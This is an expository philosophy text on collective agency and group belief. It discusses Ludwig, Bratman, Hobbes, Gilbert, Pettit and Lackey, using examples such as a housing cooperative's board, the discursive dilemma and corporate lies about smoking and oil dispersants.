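Proxies usually have much more freedom than a spokesperson with a script. A human resources department decides whom to hire, and an admissions committee decides which students to take. When President Truman ordered the desegregation of the armed forces, the United States desegregated them. Most members of a group may not know about such an act until it is over, so it seems wrong to say they did it intentionally.

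Ludwig agrees, but thinks this is no reason to deny that they did it. A person can do something intentionally under one description and not under another. If I authorize someone to invest my money as she thinks best, and she buys shares in a railway, I have bought the shares, and I am intentionally managing my investments through her. But I did not intentionally buy railway shares, because I did not have them in mind. Similarly, a club may leave it to its president to hire office staff. If the president hires John Smith and Mary Jones, the club has hired them. Its members intended the club to hire staff, but had no intention about Smith or Jones.

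This departs from ordinary speech, since people would normally say that a company intentionally announced a policy its directors spent a year preparing. Ludwig therefore recognizes a second, "organizational" sense of "intentionally." In that sense, the company acted intentionally because the announcement was the deliberate result of an approved procedure, carried out by the people with the power to do so.

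The second sense brings Ludwig close to Tuomela. To find out what a company did on purpose, both would look at the intentions of a few people in authority. They still disagree about the employees who knew nothing about the policy. For Tuomela, it is enough that these employees ought to go along with it. Ludwig counts them as agents of the announcement, though they intended, at most, that the company adopt suitable policies.

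A spokesperson's freedom also makes it harder to tell which of her words belong to the group. Ludwig sorts what she says at a press conference into several kinds. When she explains a policy in her own words, the group is speaking through her, though it would be misleading to say that the group said exactly those words. When she calls on a reporter, she is doing her own job, and the institution is not calling on anyone. If she replies that she does not know, the group may still have a policy on the question. She may also joke with the reporters or say something personal. All of this assumes that she stays within her authority. If she exceeds it, there may be no authorization to make her statement the group's.

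### Chains of authorization and people who join late

In a large organization, the person who acts was usually appointed by someone who was also appointed. Ludwig argues that if the members authorize a board to appoint managers, nothing the managers do in the organization's name would count as its act without that authorization. On his account, the members are therefore constitutive agents of what the managers do, and of what the managers' own appointees do. As the chain of appointments gets longer, the members become more distant causes of these acts, but their authorization remains part of what makes each one an act of the organization.

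Most members of an organization were not there when it began, which is a difficulty for this account. Ludwig answers that joining is itself something a person does. A university exists only because people accept their positions in it, so a porter who takes a job there accepts its whole structure of roles along with his own. He thereby joins the other members in authorizing the people who hold those roles. He need not know what the roles are, and Ludwig compares him to someone who accepts a contract without reading the fine print.

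Suppose a nurse takes a job at a hospital in May. In October the hospital appoints a new head of communications, whose first announcement is that the nurse's ward will close. On Ludwig's account, the nurse is one of the agents of that announcement.

The announcement would have been just as official if the nurse had never worked there, but that is a weak objection to the claim that she contributed to it. If fifty officers surround a house and one goes home, the house is still surrounded, but while that officer was there, she was one of the people surrounding it. Ludwig can say the same about the nurse, because her acceptance is one of many that keep the hospital's roles in existence.

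The comparison with fine print is more doubtful. A contract's unread terms exist when somebody signs it, but in May nobody had appointed the new head of communications or thought of closing the ward. The nurse accepted, at most, an arrangement that gave some people the power to make appointments. She did not endorse the October appointment by accepting the job, and she can consistently think it was a disgrace. Ludwig should not want to say that she endorsed it, given what he says about the club that hired John Smith. He needs only the weaker claim that she endorsed the power under which the hospital made the appointment.

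That claim is plausible, but it makes her contribution very small. Ludwig writes that taking a job amounts to authorization of the organization's proxies, "or at least acceptance of them", as one's representatives. The reporters in the briefing room also accept the spokesperson's role. If the nurse has merely accepted that certain people speak for the hospital, she differs from a patient who accepts the same thing only in belonging to the hospital. But the question was whether the hospital's acts are hers in any interesting sense. A critic could reasonably say that Ludwig has described what it is to belong to an organization that acts, but has not shown that all its members are acting.

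A referee asked Ludwig whether agency this thin matters for responsibility. He answers that nothing follows directly from it about what a member is responsible for. When harm is done at the end of a chain of appointments, the people who made the first appointment are responsible largely to the extent that they were careless in choosing, setting policy or supervising. An ordinary member's obligations depend on what she knows, her role, and whether she could leave without undue hardship or work for change from inside. But he thinks she cannot be indifferent, since the proxies act in her name too. This seems a sensible view of the nurse, since it makes her responsibility depend mostly on the particular facts and very little on her being an agent of the announcement. Whether taking the job also gives her a reason to regard the closure as partly her own decision is a further question about consent.

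Bratman raises a different objection to the claim that members accept the structure. Ludwig requires this acceptance to include we-intentions in favour of the institution's working as it does. Bratman's counterexample, taken from the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, is a judge who does her job properly for the salary and has no intention about the legal system as a whole. She intends to do what counts as her part, but this is an ordinary intention about her own conduct. Ludwig's account therefore has the strange result that she is not a member of the state, because she has not accepted the rules in the required sense, and that talk about what the state does is not directly about what she does.

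Ludwig doubts that there are such judges, since people who work in government have accepted their roles. Bratman observes that this is plausible if accepting a role means understanding how it works and performing it, but much less plausible if it means sharing an intention that the institution should function. He suggests relaxing the requirement so that a person can also take part in accepting the rules if she follows them for reasons that other people's we-intentions have given her, such as a salary they arranged. The judge would then be a member. The change would also help Ludwig account for the bored and resentful employees common in any large organization. But it would weaken his claim that every member has signed up to the whole, because some would be responding only to incentives.

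### Outsiders who act for the group

Proxies often come from outside the group, as when a club hires a lawyer or a company uses a public relations firm. A group can also let an outsider choose its proxies. Ludwig sees no problem with any of this, because the outsider still gets her power from the members, not from a court as the child's guardian does.

On Ludwig's account, the agents of a group's announcement are the group's members, so a spokesperson from an outside public relations firm is not one of its agents. Bratman finds this odd. Ludwig might reply that she is the agent of the utterance that serves as the announcement, just as an attorney who signs the papers for a client's house sale is the agent of the signing but not of the sale.

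But the oddity remains under Ludwig's own test. He holds that a person is an agent of an event if something she does makes up part of it, and the speaker's words are the largest part of an announcement. By that test the hired spokesperson is at least as much an agent of the announcement as a member who was asleep at the time. Ludwig's analysis of sentences about groups excludes her because it counts only members. He could avoid this result by requiring all the members to be agents of the event while allowing other people to be agents of it too.

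Corporations make the problem worse. According to Bratman, Ludwig's book proposes that the members of a corporation are the people who own its shares. If so, a statement about what the corporation did is about what the shareowners did. It is about someone who bought ten shares online and forgot about them, but not directly about managers who own no shares, even if they planned the whole thing. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with Ludwig's later remark that accepting even a lowly job makes a person a member. He could distinguish the corporation in the legal sense from the organization that people work for, but he would then have to say which of them announced the layoff.

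### Citizens who never joined

Most citizens became members of their state at birth, and nobody asked them to accept anything. If France's members are its citizens, then when France signs a treaty, the group seems to act without a contribution from many of its members. This is probably the most serious challenge to Ludwig's thesis, because he can't appeal to a moment when these citizens accepted membership.

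His reply compares such citizens to honorary members of a bowling club. A club might make the mayor an honorary member without asking her, and then vote to enter a tournament. It would be silly to say that the club cannot have entered because the mayor had no part in it. We would say that "member" covers both people who take part in the club under its rules and people whom the club has put on a list. Only the first group's contributions matter to what the club does.

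Bratman reports that Ludwig, in his 2017 book, calls citizenship in many states a hybrid role. It is a status role for citizens who accept it, and for the others it is a position that the rules give them without requiring their acceptance. The state's acts are the acts of its endorsing members, the citizens who accept the role.

The reply is consistent with his treatment of guardians, and it avoids the implausible view that a newborn baby has authorized the foreign ministry. But it protects the thesis by narrowing it. "A group acts only if all its members contribute" seemed to cover everyone who belongs to a group, and it now applies only to people who have accepted the group's arrangements. Since accepting them is itself the contribution, it follows trivially that everyone who has accepted them has contributed. The thesis still has some content, because it denies that France is an agent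 over and above the French people who accept its institutions. It is much less informative about a citizen who has never accepted them and whose life the treaty affects as much as anyone's.

The comparison with the bowling club is also limited, because honorary membership requires nothing of the mayor and she can ignore it, while a citizen who doesn't accept her state still has to obey its laws and pay for its decisions. On Ludwig's account, the citizen did not act, which is correct, but the account does not address what the state may do to her. Ludwig also leaves the cases of people who were forced to join, or who joined under false pretences, for discussion elsewhere.

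### Announcements without group beliefs

If a group is not an agent over and above its members, it has no mind to hold a belief. Ludwig's main question in *The Ontology of Collective Action* is whether sentences about what groups do require group agents in order to be true, not whether some groups happen to be agents. He thinks these sentences can be true without group agents.

He also argues directly against group minds, as Bratman explains. Ludwig follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in holding that nothing can have one belief or intention without having others. A person who believes that it is raining also has beliefs about water, clouds and getting wet, and this whole web of attitudes explains what she does. Organizations have no such web. A committee's supposed mind might be "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts."

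List and Pettit accept that an agent needs a rich set of attitudes, but argue that some groups have one. Bratman wonders whether groups need one at all. Perhaps human agency depends on a rich web of attitudes and institutional agency is a different kind that does not. Ludwig could then keep his whole account of roles and authorization and present it as an explanation of what institutional agency is. His argument about proxies does not depend on who is right, since people can authorize a spokesperson whether or not their group has a mind.

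On Ludwig's account, a group that announces something commits itself to its members acting as if it were true when they act as the group. They are to treat the matter as settled wherever it bears on the group's decisions, though none of them need believe it.

His example, a case of the discursive dilemma, is a book club that wants to meet somewhere central, comfortable and quiet. The members agree to judge a café by voting separately on each requirement. A third think a particular café is central and comfortable but noisy, another third think it is comfortable and quiet but not central, and the rest think it is quiet and central but uncomfortable. Each requirement therefore passes with two thirds of the votes, and the club's official position is that the café is suitable, although no member thinks so. If the club announces this position, its members commit themselves to acting on it when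 they choose where to meet, but they are not reporting anybody's belief.

On Ludwig's view, a group cannot be insincere by failing to believe what it announces. Its announcement is insincere if the group is not committed, at the time, to acting in accordance with it. Tobacco companies denied that smoking causes cancer and behaved in the marketplace as if they believed their denials. But inside the companies, decision-makers assumed that smoking does cause cancer when they planned how to confuse the public debate and undermine the research. A company's public behavior is therefore not enough to show whether it is sincere.

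### The cooperative's manager

Suppose the housing cooperative's manager tells a local newspaper that the field is unsafe for housing. The board adopted that position and she is authorized to speak for it, so on Ludwig's account the cooperative has announced that the field is unsafe. The manager has taken the last step in an act that depends on several earlier authorizations. The members accept rules under which the wards elect delegates, the delegates hired her, and the board gave her the message.

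Every endorsing member is therefore an agent of the announcement. This includes the seven delegates who do not believe the claim, and a member who moved in last month, did not vote for any of the delegates and has never heard of the manager. It excludes anyone listed as a member by mistake. Ludwig's analysis also excludes the manager if she is not a member, even though only her words appear in the newspaper.

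The members did not all announce this position intentionally. At most they shared an intention that the board should settle the cooperative's positions and that someone should make them public. The board deliberately adopted this position, so in the organizational sense the cooperative announced it on purpose. If a reporter asks whether the field was ever a rubbish tip and the manager says she doesn't know, she is reporting only her own ignorance, and the board may have a report on the subject. If she adds that she wouldn't let her own children play there, that is her own opinion.

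The announcement was sincere if the cooperative was committed at the time to acting as if the field were unsafe, even though only two delegates believed it was. If the board had instructed an agent that same evening to market the field as ideal building land, that would be strong evidence that the announcement was insincere. The evidence would be just as strong if all nine delegates privately believed the ground was dangerous.

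The same account covers the sale. If the board authorizes the manager to sign the contract and she signs, the cooperative has sold the field, and so each endorsing member has had a part in selling it. The four delegates who voted against the sale took part in deciding it by voting, and they accepted the rules that made five votes enough. The other 891 members didn't vote on the sale, and most of them contributed only by accepting the rules and perhaps by voting for a delegate. If the buyer later sues over a hidden defect in the land, these members can't truthfully say that the sale had nothing to do with them. But they didn't necessarily do anything wrong. On Ludwig's view, their share of any blame would depend on factors such as what they knew and whether they could have stopped the sale.

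## Hobbes, Gilbert and Pettit on authorizing a voice for the group

Ludwig relies on the members' authorization to explain whose act the manager's announcement is. Authorization may also turn 900 separate people into something that can have a position at all. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed this in 1651, and Gilbert and Pettit hold similar views today.

### One representative and many authors

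In *Leviathan*, Hobbes traces the word "person" to the Latin for an actor's mask and uses it for anyone who speaks or acts, whether for himself or for someone else. A lawyer who speaks for a client is an "actor" playing the client's part. The client is the "author" of what the lawyer does, because he owns the action much as he might own a house. An agreement the actor makes binds the author as if the author had made it himself, but only if it falls within the actor's commission.

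Hobbes holds that a crowd, which has many voices and no single will, becomes one person when one representative speaks for all its members with the consent of each. The group is one because of "the Unity of the Representer, not the Unity of the Represented", so its members need to agree only on who represents them. Because they remain many, each of them is individually an author of what the representative does in their name. They own everything he does if they gave him unlimited authority, and otherwise only what he does within the limits they set.

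On this view, the cooperative's 900 members can have one position on the field, however much they disagree about it, because they share one board.

Hobbes requires very little for something to be one person. He says that an overseer can represent a bridge and a rector can represent a church. A bridge cannot authorize anybody, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. A guardian can represent a child, but the child is not an author of what the guardian does unless he later reaches the age of reason and judges it reasonable. Ludwig treats guardians similarly. The bridge example also shows that when Hobbes calls a multitude one person, he need not mean that it has a mind.

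The representative can be an assembly, in which case the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. Hobbes reasons that opposing votes cancel each other out, leaving the surplus votes uncontradicted. When the cooperative's board voted 5 to 4 to sell the field, the four votes against cancelled four of the votes in favour, and the remaining vote carried the motion.

Hobbes saw that an assembly with an even number of members is often "mute" because its votes are tied. If one of the five delegates who favoured the sale had been ill, the board would have split 4 to 4. He adds that a tie can still settle some questions. A court that divides evenly on whether to condemn a man has acquitted him, and an assembly that divides evenly on whether to act now has in effect chosen to wait, so the cooperative would have kept its field for the time being. Hobbes also rejects assemblies in which every member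 has a veto, since they tend to be unable to decide when the stakes are highest.

People who voted for a different representative are authors too. In Hobbes's account of how a state begins, everyone agrees with everyone else to authorize whomever the majority chooses, and this agreement covers the losing side. Nor does fear undo the arrangement. A conqueror who spares the defeated on condition that they submit acquires sovereign power over them, just as a ruler whom people have chosen does. (Rousseau denied that a people could hand over its will to representatives at all.)

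### "You decide where we go"

In Hobbes's theory, each member separately authorizes the representative, whereas Gilbert starts from something the members do together. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) approaches this through an ordinary decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Café Rosso, then absent-mindedly walks the other way. Since she has not changed her mind, she has made a mistake, even if she chose the café on a whim. Her decision gave her a reason to go there, though she can cancel the decision whenever she likes.

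A joint commitment is the counterpart of such a decision for two or more people. Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says, "Yes! Let's." Each has openly expressed readiness to commit them both, and each knows that the other has. That is enough to commit them to dancing together, and neither can cancel the commitment alone.

People can jointly commit to a belief as well as to an action. They commit to believing something "as a body", which means that together they should talk and act, as far as possible, like a single believer. If Betty and Joe are jointly committed to the belief that Joe is a brilliant mathematician, Betty must not look amazed when he says he is about to prove an important theorem, but she need not personally think he is brilliant.

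Joint commitments also give the parties rights against one another. If two people are walking together and one strides ahead, the other has the standing to tell her to slow down. Gilbert distinguishes having this standing from being justified in using it. If the faster walker were so sensitive that a rebuke would make her seriously ill, it would be wrong to rebuke her, but her companion would still have the standing to do so.

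Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, distinguishes basic from non-basic joint commitments. A commitment is basic if each party helped create it by expressing readiness for that very commitment, as Bob and Lily did. It is non-basic if it depends on an earlier, basic commitment that authorized some person or body to make new commitments for the group. For example, Jim says to Jack, "You decide where we go from here," and Jack agrees. When Jack later announces that they will stop in five minutes, he commits them both to that plan. Jim expressed no readiness to stop then and may not want to, but he can't object that the plan has nothing to do with him.

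The cooperative could work in the same way. If the members are jointly committed to letting the board decide what happens to their land, the board's vote commits all 900 of them to endorsing the sale as a body, including the four delegates who opposed it and a member who is abroad. If one of the four tells the buyer that the field isn't for sale, any other member has the standing to rebuke him. Tuomela would agree that the delegate ought to accept the sale, but Gilbert adds that he owes this to the other members.

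For Gilbert, people do something together if they are jointly committed to a goal and enough of them act on that commitment in a way that serves the goal. Unlike Ludwig, she does not require every member to contribute to the sale itself, so a few delegates, the manager and a lawyer are probably enough to sell a field.

But every member still has to be a party to the background commitment. Tollefsen reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that Tuomela thinks this is too much to expect of a large organization. Gilbert's account suits a reading club or a committee with no formal way of deciding things, but IBM can believe that its profits are down without every worker on the assembly line having expressed readiness to believe this with the others as a body. It isn't plausible that the workers expressed this readiness silently, by failing to object.

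Tollefsen also reports Gilbert's suggested reply, that joint commitment explains the belief of the board of directors and a convention makes the board's belief the corporation's. This removes the main difficulty, since nobody on the assembly line has to take any attitude to the profits. But it leaves open whose convention it is. Gilbert explains conventions themselves by joint commitment, so if the convention belongs to the whole workforce, the workers must at some point have expressed readiness to let the board's view count as the company's. It is much easier to believe that they did this, because people do it when they take the job and follow instructions. Gilbert also allows that a large population can become jointly committed slowly, without most of its members ever meeting.

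The reply that appeals to convention differs from the one that appeals to non-basic commitments. If only the directors are jointly committed to the belief, and it is attributed to IBM merely by convention, a worker who contradicts it at a trade fair has broken no commitment to the belief itself, though she may have broken the convention. If the workers authorized the board to commit them, she has broken a commitment to which she is a party. The second reply is a stronger claim about members' obligations, so it needs better evidence that the members gave the authorization.

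Like Hobbes, Gilbert does not require that people join freely. A person under heavy pressure can still intend to enter a joint commitment, which is enough. Leaving is harder, because one party normally can't withdraw without the others' agreement. Gilbert makes an exception where people have, in effect, agreed in advance through a background understanding to let each other leave. Housing cooperatives, for example, usually let members resign after giving notice, and we can read that rule as such an understanding.

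### Going along with a voice

Pettit (2023) requires less of members than Gilbert does and more of the group. In *Five elements of group agency*, members need only acquiesce, by playing their own parts and accepting that others will play theirs, but the group must be able to pursue its goals across a range of circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A company or a church has procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, even when its personnel change too.

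The acquiescence must be intentional, though Pettit sets a low standard for this. Someone who climbs dangerous mountains knowing the risk to his health takes that risk intentionally in a weak sense, even though he would rather avoid it. Similarly, an employee who cares only about her wages is a member if she foresees that following instructions will help the company to function. The salaried judge who was a problem for Ludwig's account also counts as a member, because she knows that her rulings keep the legal system going, which is all Pettit requires.

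Acquiescence need not be voluntary. Pettit imagines workers who join a company because they would otherwise starve. They have no acceptable choice, and if the terms are exploitative they are also unwilling, but they still join knowingly. This knowing participation distinguishes human groups from a beehive or an ant colony, where no individual has any discretion over the pattern that the members' behavior produces.

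Pettit follows Hobbes on what the members acquiesce in. In the simplest arrangement, a single spokesperson states the group's aims and assumptions, updates them as circumstances change, and assigns people their tasks. Her words settle the group's attitudes rather than merely report them. If she says that the group wants to expand, it wants to expand because she said so and the members are prepared to act accordingly. She has far more power than Perino had at the White House or than the cooperative's manager has. Her closest counterpart in the cooperative is the board.

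### Why copying a dictator or a majority is not enough

Pettit says that the dictator model, in which one man's wishes and opinions settle everything a group wants and thinks, "is not of interest in itself", partly because few groups work that way. An observer could also just as well describe such a group as a single agent, the dictator, who has acquired many extra hands. Pettit's *How to tell if a group is an agent* (2014) makes the related claim that group agents are not mere "fronts for individual agents".

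A majority vote, Hobbes's alternative to a single ruler, looks more promising because no individual's mind settles the result. An assembly can vote on the general framework and leave particular matters to smaller bodies, while keeping the power to step in. The cooperative is organized roughly this way.

But Pettit, like his co-author List, thinks that majority voting has a deeper defect. The group adopts the majority's opinion on each question unchanged, as it would a dictator's, and the majority's opinions on different questions may not even be consistent with one another.

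Suppose the cooperative's board has to decide whether to take out a loan to repair the roof of its largest building. All nine delegates agree that the cooperative should borrow if and only if the roof is failing and the repair is affordable. The delegates fall into three blocs of three, and each delegate answers consistently.

| | Is the roof failing? | Is the repair affordable? | Should we borrow? |
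|---|---|---|---|
| Northern wards (3 delegates) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Central wards (3) | Yes | No | No |
| Southern wards (3) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority of the board | Yes, 6 to 3 | Yes, 6 to 3 | No, 6 to 3 |

Majorities hold that the roof is failing, that the repair is affordable, and that the cooperative should not borrow. Given the policy, these views contradict one another, though nobody on the board has made a mistake in reasoning. The contradiction arises because different majorities support the two conditions, and only the three northern delegates belong to both.

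This is the discursive dilemma, which Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalizes from a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges. A court might have to hold a defendant liable if and only if he caused the harm and had a duty of care. If the judges vote only on liability, they may find him not liable, but if they vote on each condition and derive the verdict from those votes, they may find him liable. Pettit calls these the conclusion-centred and premise-centred procedures. The cooperative's board would refuse the loan under the first and grant it under the second.

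The procedures' results can differ more than they do here. Ludwig's book club followed the premise-centred procedure and endorsed a café that none of its members thought suitable. In a similar example of Pettit's, the same procedure commits a worker-owned firm to giving up a pay rise for safety equipment, though every worker opposes the sacrifice.

The votes can take place months apart. Pettit imagines a political party that rules out tax increases in March and promises more defence spending in June. In September its members vote on whether to increase other spending. Even if each member has a consistent budget in mind, the three majorities may commit the party to spending more on everything without raising taxes. A group that keeps a record of its decisions will sooner or later face a question that those decisions have already settled.

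Requiring unanimity would avoid the dilemma, but then the cooperative's board would have no view on any of the three questions. This is the mute assembly Hobbes warned against. A cleverer way of counting votes doesn't help much either. List and Pettit proved an early impossibility theorem in 2002, and results of this kind show that roughly any procedure can run into the same problem if it settles the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone.

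Hobbes treats one man and one assembly as alternative ways of giving a multitude a single will, but the loan shows an important difference between them. If the members had left the decision to the manager alone, her answers would have been consistent as long as she was. With nine delegates, each consistent and properly authorized, the cooperative can still end up with positions that nobody could carry out. It can have a policy of borrowing when both conditions hold, accept that both hold, and refuse the loan.

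This is also a difficulty for accounts based on mutual awareness or acceptance, including Gilbert's and Tuomela's. Pettit points out that members might adopt a convention that the group's judgment is whatever most of them currently vote for. Everybody would know and follow the convention, but the group's judgments could still be inconsistent. On Tuomela's analysis, the board seems to have given the cooperative three views that its members ought to keep accepting together, though they can't act on all three.

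### Constructing a voice

Pettit's solution is to have the delegates check the results of their votes for consistency. In the simplest version, the straw vote, they vote on each question as it arises and check the result against earlier ones. If it is consistent, they adopt it provisionally. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which to give up.

On the loan, the cooperative's board would see the conflict when it reached the third vote. It could then borrow after all, decide that the repair is not affordable, or decide that the roof is not failing. (It could also abandon the policy, but all nine delegates support it.) Whichever it chooses, it must adopt at least one position that six of the nine delegates reject. The cooperative's views then no longer match the majority's on every question. Pettit calls such a voice "constructed", and argues that a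 group that forms its views this way has a mind of its own.

Pettit argues that a group must often let its past judgments determine new ones, because a party that dropped an old commitment whenever it became inconvenient would lose its supporters' trust. This favours the premise-centred procedure, though a group may sometimes revise a premise.

However, a fixed rule of following past votes gives a great deal of power to whoever sets the agenda. This would happen if the cooperative's board took one vote at each monthly meeting and always treated earlier results as binding.

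| Order of the questions | What the first two votes settle | What the board must then say |
|---|---|---|
| Roof, cost, loan | The roof is failing and the repair is affordable | Borrow |
| Roof, loan, cost | The roof is failing and there will be no loan | The repair is not affordable |
| Cost, loan, roof | The repair is affordable and there will be no loan | The roof is not failing |

The delegates' opinions are the same in every row. In the last row, the cooperative's official position is that the roof is sound, although six of the nine delegates think it is failing and nobody has inspected it again. The discussion that Pettit's procedure requires at this point matters because it gives the delegates a chance to notice that one of their answers is better supported than another.

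Other versions of the repair give a small committee the power to check the votes for consistency and recommend or even dictate a change. Or a committee could list the consistent combinations and let the other members choose among them. There are four here: borrow because both conditions hold, or refuse the loan because one, the other or both fail. If each bloc votes for the combination it believes, the first three get three votes each and the last gets none, so the board again has no position to state until somebody compromises. Pettit admits that a group may fail to resolve an inconsistency and might have to dissolve.

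Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how this process starts. Pettit thinks people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but undertaking something looks like an act, and it is hard to see how a group could act before it is an agent. Pettit's beach example suggests an answer. The strangers who form the human chain act together without being a group agent, so the delegates could presumably adopt a rule for checking their votes in the same way. They would then become a group agent as they follow the rule.

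A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the cooperative has a mind. Ludwig concludes only that the book club's members have committed themselves to acting on its view of the café. Pettit argues that if the board reliably notices conflicts, revises its positions and acts on the results over time, it does what we expect of a believer, and he sees no good reason to treat this as mere appearance. He grants that such a believer is unusual, since it has no perception or memory of its own and makes only yes-or-no judgments on the narrow range of matters that concern it. He also denies that it could exist without its members.

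This partly answers the objection that a committee's mind would be nearly empty. According to Pettit, people who treat a group as an agent ascribe to it more than it has announced. If the cooperative's board has resolved that the roof is failing, and that a failing roof makes the top floor unsafe, we can expect it to act as if the top floor were unsafe before anyone proposes a motion about it. We fill out the beliefs of individual people in the same way. But this works only for groups that do draw such conclusions. A board that met once a year and forgot its past resolutions would give us little reason to ascribe anything further to it.

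### Promises and avowals

A group whose members follow an authorized voice can also commit itself to outsiders. Pettit explains this by comparing ways people talk about their own minds. If I merely *report* that I intend to come to your party and then stay at home, I can excuse myself by saying either that I was wrong about what I intended or that I changed my mind. If I *avow* the intention, I give up the first excuse. If I *pledge* it, I give up both, so you have more reason to rely on me.

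A group's authorized voice creates the group's intentions, so it cannot be wrong about them in the way that I can be wrong about mine. Whatever it says about them is therefore at least an avowal. This is true of the cooperative's board, but not always of its manager. She could misread the minutes and tell a newspaper the opposite of what the board resolved, and the cooperative could then fairly reply that she had got its view wrong.

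A group can pledge an intention when the benefit of being trusted is great enough to keep it from reconsidering. It cannot pledge a belief, because beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence, which the group doesn't control. If the cooperative's board authorizes the manager to promise the buyer that the sale of the field will go ahead, the cooperative can't later excuse itself by saying that it has changed its mind. But it can only avow its belief about whether the ground is safe. If a survey next year shows that the ground is sound, the cooperative can say that it has changed its mind, and the neighbour who lost money can't accuse it of breaking a promise, though he may have other complaints.

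## Whether a group believes its official position

The neighbour who lost money might say that the cooperative lied to him. A liar states something she believes to be false, so his complaint depends on what the cooperative believed when its manager told the newspaper that the field was unsafe. The board had properly adopted that position, although only two of its nine delegates believed it. If a group believes any position it properly adopts, the cooperative said what it believed and did not lie.

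Jennifer Lackey argues that a group could far too easily escape the charge of lying if, as Gilbert and Tuomela both hold, it believed whatever the relevant members had jointly accepted as its view. She makes this case in a 2020 article, *Group Belief: Lessons from Lies and Bullshit*, and in her book *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021).

### The tobacco company and the oil company

Lackey's first case concerns the tobacco company Philip Morris, though she stipulates what the directors think. They know and believe the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer and heart disease. Because so much money is at stake, they all agree that the company's official position is that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for health. The company then publishes this in all its advertising.

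On the positional account, the company now believes that smoking is harmless, because its operative members have jointly accepted the claim in their official positions. Gilbert's account gives the same result, since the directors are jointly committed to speaking and acting like a single believer. The advertisements would then be sincere, and the directors would have kept the company from lying just by agreeing to accept a false claim. The reviewer of *The Epistemology of Groups* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this objection compelling and agrees with Lackey that such accounts make group belief too voluntary.

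Lackey's second case is based on the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, after which BP sprayed dispersants to help clean up the oil and environmental groups said the chemicals were toxic. In her version, BP's executives meet, jointly accept that the dispersants are safe, and announce this through the major media. They have no opinion on whether the dispersants are safe, and they don't care, because their aim is to protect the company's money and reputation. Lackey calls this "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar has to pay attention to the facts to hide them, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose. Here too, if joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the company seems to believe its statement sincerely.

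Shokri discusses Tuomela's example of a communist party whose members all accept, in their party roles, that capitalist countries will soon perish, though none of them believes it. Tuomela says that the party has the belief but calls it "spurious". Shokri replies that a spurious belief is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can take a claim to be true while thinking it false. Shokri adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe to show the difference between treating something as true and believing it. A shopper with butter on his list puts margarine in his basket. He may have mistaken it for butter, or he may know it is margarine and cross "butter" off the list anyway because the shop has none. Either way he treats the margarine as butter, but he believes it is butter only if he mistook it. An account based only on what the members treat as true can't distinguish a group that believes something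 from one that is pretending.

Tuomela's later view, that groups accept claims but never believe them, avoids the objection because it doesn't imply that Philip Morris believes its advertisements. But it makes the lie harder to explain. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, summarizes Lackey's point that a group must be able to believe and assert things before it can lie. *When do groups know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, concludes that if BP really lied about the dispersants, it believed they were unsafe. Someone who denies that groups have beliefs must either conclude that companies can't lie or explain lying in another way. Ludwig takes the second option, holding that an announcement is insincere if the group isn't committed to acting on it. By this test, the real tobacco companies were insincere, because they planned on the assumption that smoking causes cancer. But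 a company that consistently acted on its false position would not count as insincere, however much its directors knew.

### Can joint acceptance be saved by adding to it?

De Ridder (2022), in *Group belief reconceived*, sets out two defences of joint acceptance that Lackey considers, before offering his own. One is that Philip Morris has two positions. The directors first agree among themselves that smoking is harmful, and then agree to tell the public the opposite. The company believes the first position and lies when it states the second.

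This may be true of some companies, but the directors in Lackey's case never take the first step. Each of them knows that smoking is harmful, and they have no need to adopt this as the company's view. On the accounts she attacks, a belief that every member shares is not automatically the group's belief. The reply does not help with the oil company either, because its managers had no earlier view.

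The other defence is to require that a group accept the claim for reasons connected with its truth. Lackey thinks her opponents can't adopt this condition, because some of their own favourite examples fail it. Suppose the members of a search committee each prefer a different candidate but all rank Alice second, and they jointly accept that Alice is the best, probably to reach agreement and not because they think it is true. Lackey also imagines the American Academy of Pediatrics adopting its position that vaccines do not cause autism out of concern for public health, while its members are still arguing about the evidence.

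She adds that the condition would exclude genuine beliefs. People come to believe things through wishful thinking, and the members of a group can talk one another into more extreme opinions. Neither process is sensitive to the truth, but the results are still beliefs.

### What Lackey asks of the operative members

Lackey's own analysis, which she calls the Group Agent Account, keeps Tuomela's operative members but asks them for belief instead of acceptance. A group believes a claim if and only if:

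1. a significant percentage of its operative members believe it, and
2. the bases of their beliefs, added together, do not form a substantively incoherent set.

Philip Morris therefore believes that smoking is harmful, because its directors do, and it lies when it denies this. BP has no belief about the dispersants, because its managers have none.

Under this analysis, the members need not agree on anything or hold a vote. According to Broncano-Berrocal, Lackey thinks that what a group can believe is limited by what its members are able to believe, not by its official business. Gilbert's Phone Committee would then believe that spandex is inappropriate for the office simply because its members do. This sounds odd, but Lackey can say that the committee does believe it, and that it is just not the committee's role to announce it.

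The second clause of Lackey's account deals with a problem she calls base fragility. In her example, all members of an English department believe that Sarah Peters is the best candidate for a post. Half believe it because they think she is highly qualified. The other half want to sabotage the department and think she is the best candidate because she is so badly qualified. Lackey denies that the department itself believes this, because its members could not use their shared opinion in deciding anything else.

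Lackey also rejects accounts that derive a group's belief from its members' opinions on the premises, as Pettit's premise-centred procedure does. *Believing is said of groups in many ways (2021)*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, paraphrases the version she attacks. Roughly, if the operative members all know that a claim is true exactly when several premises are all true, the group believes the claim when a majority believes each premise.

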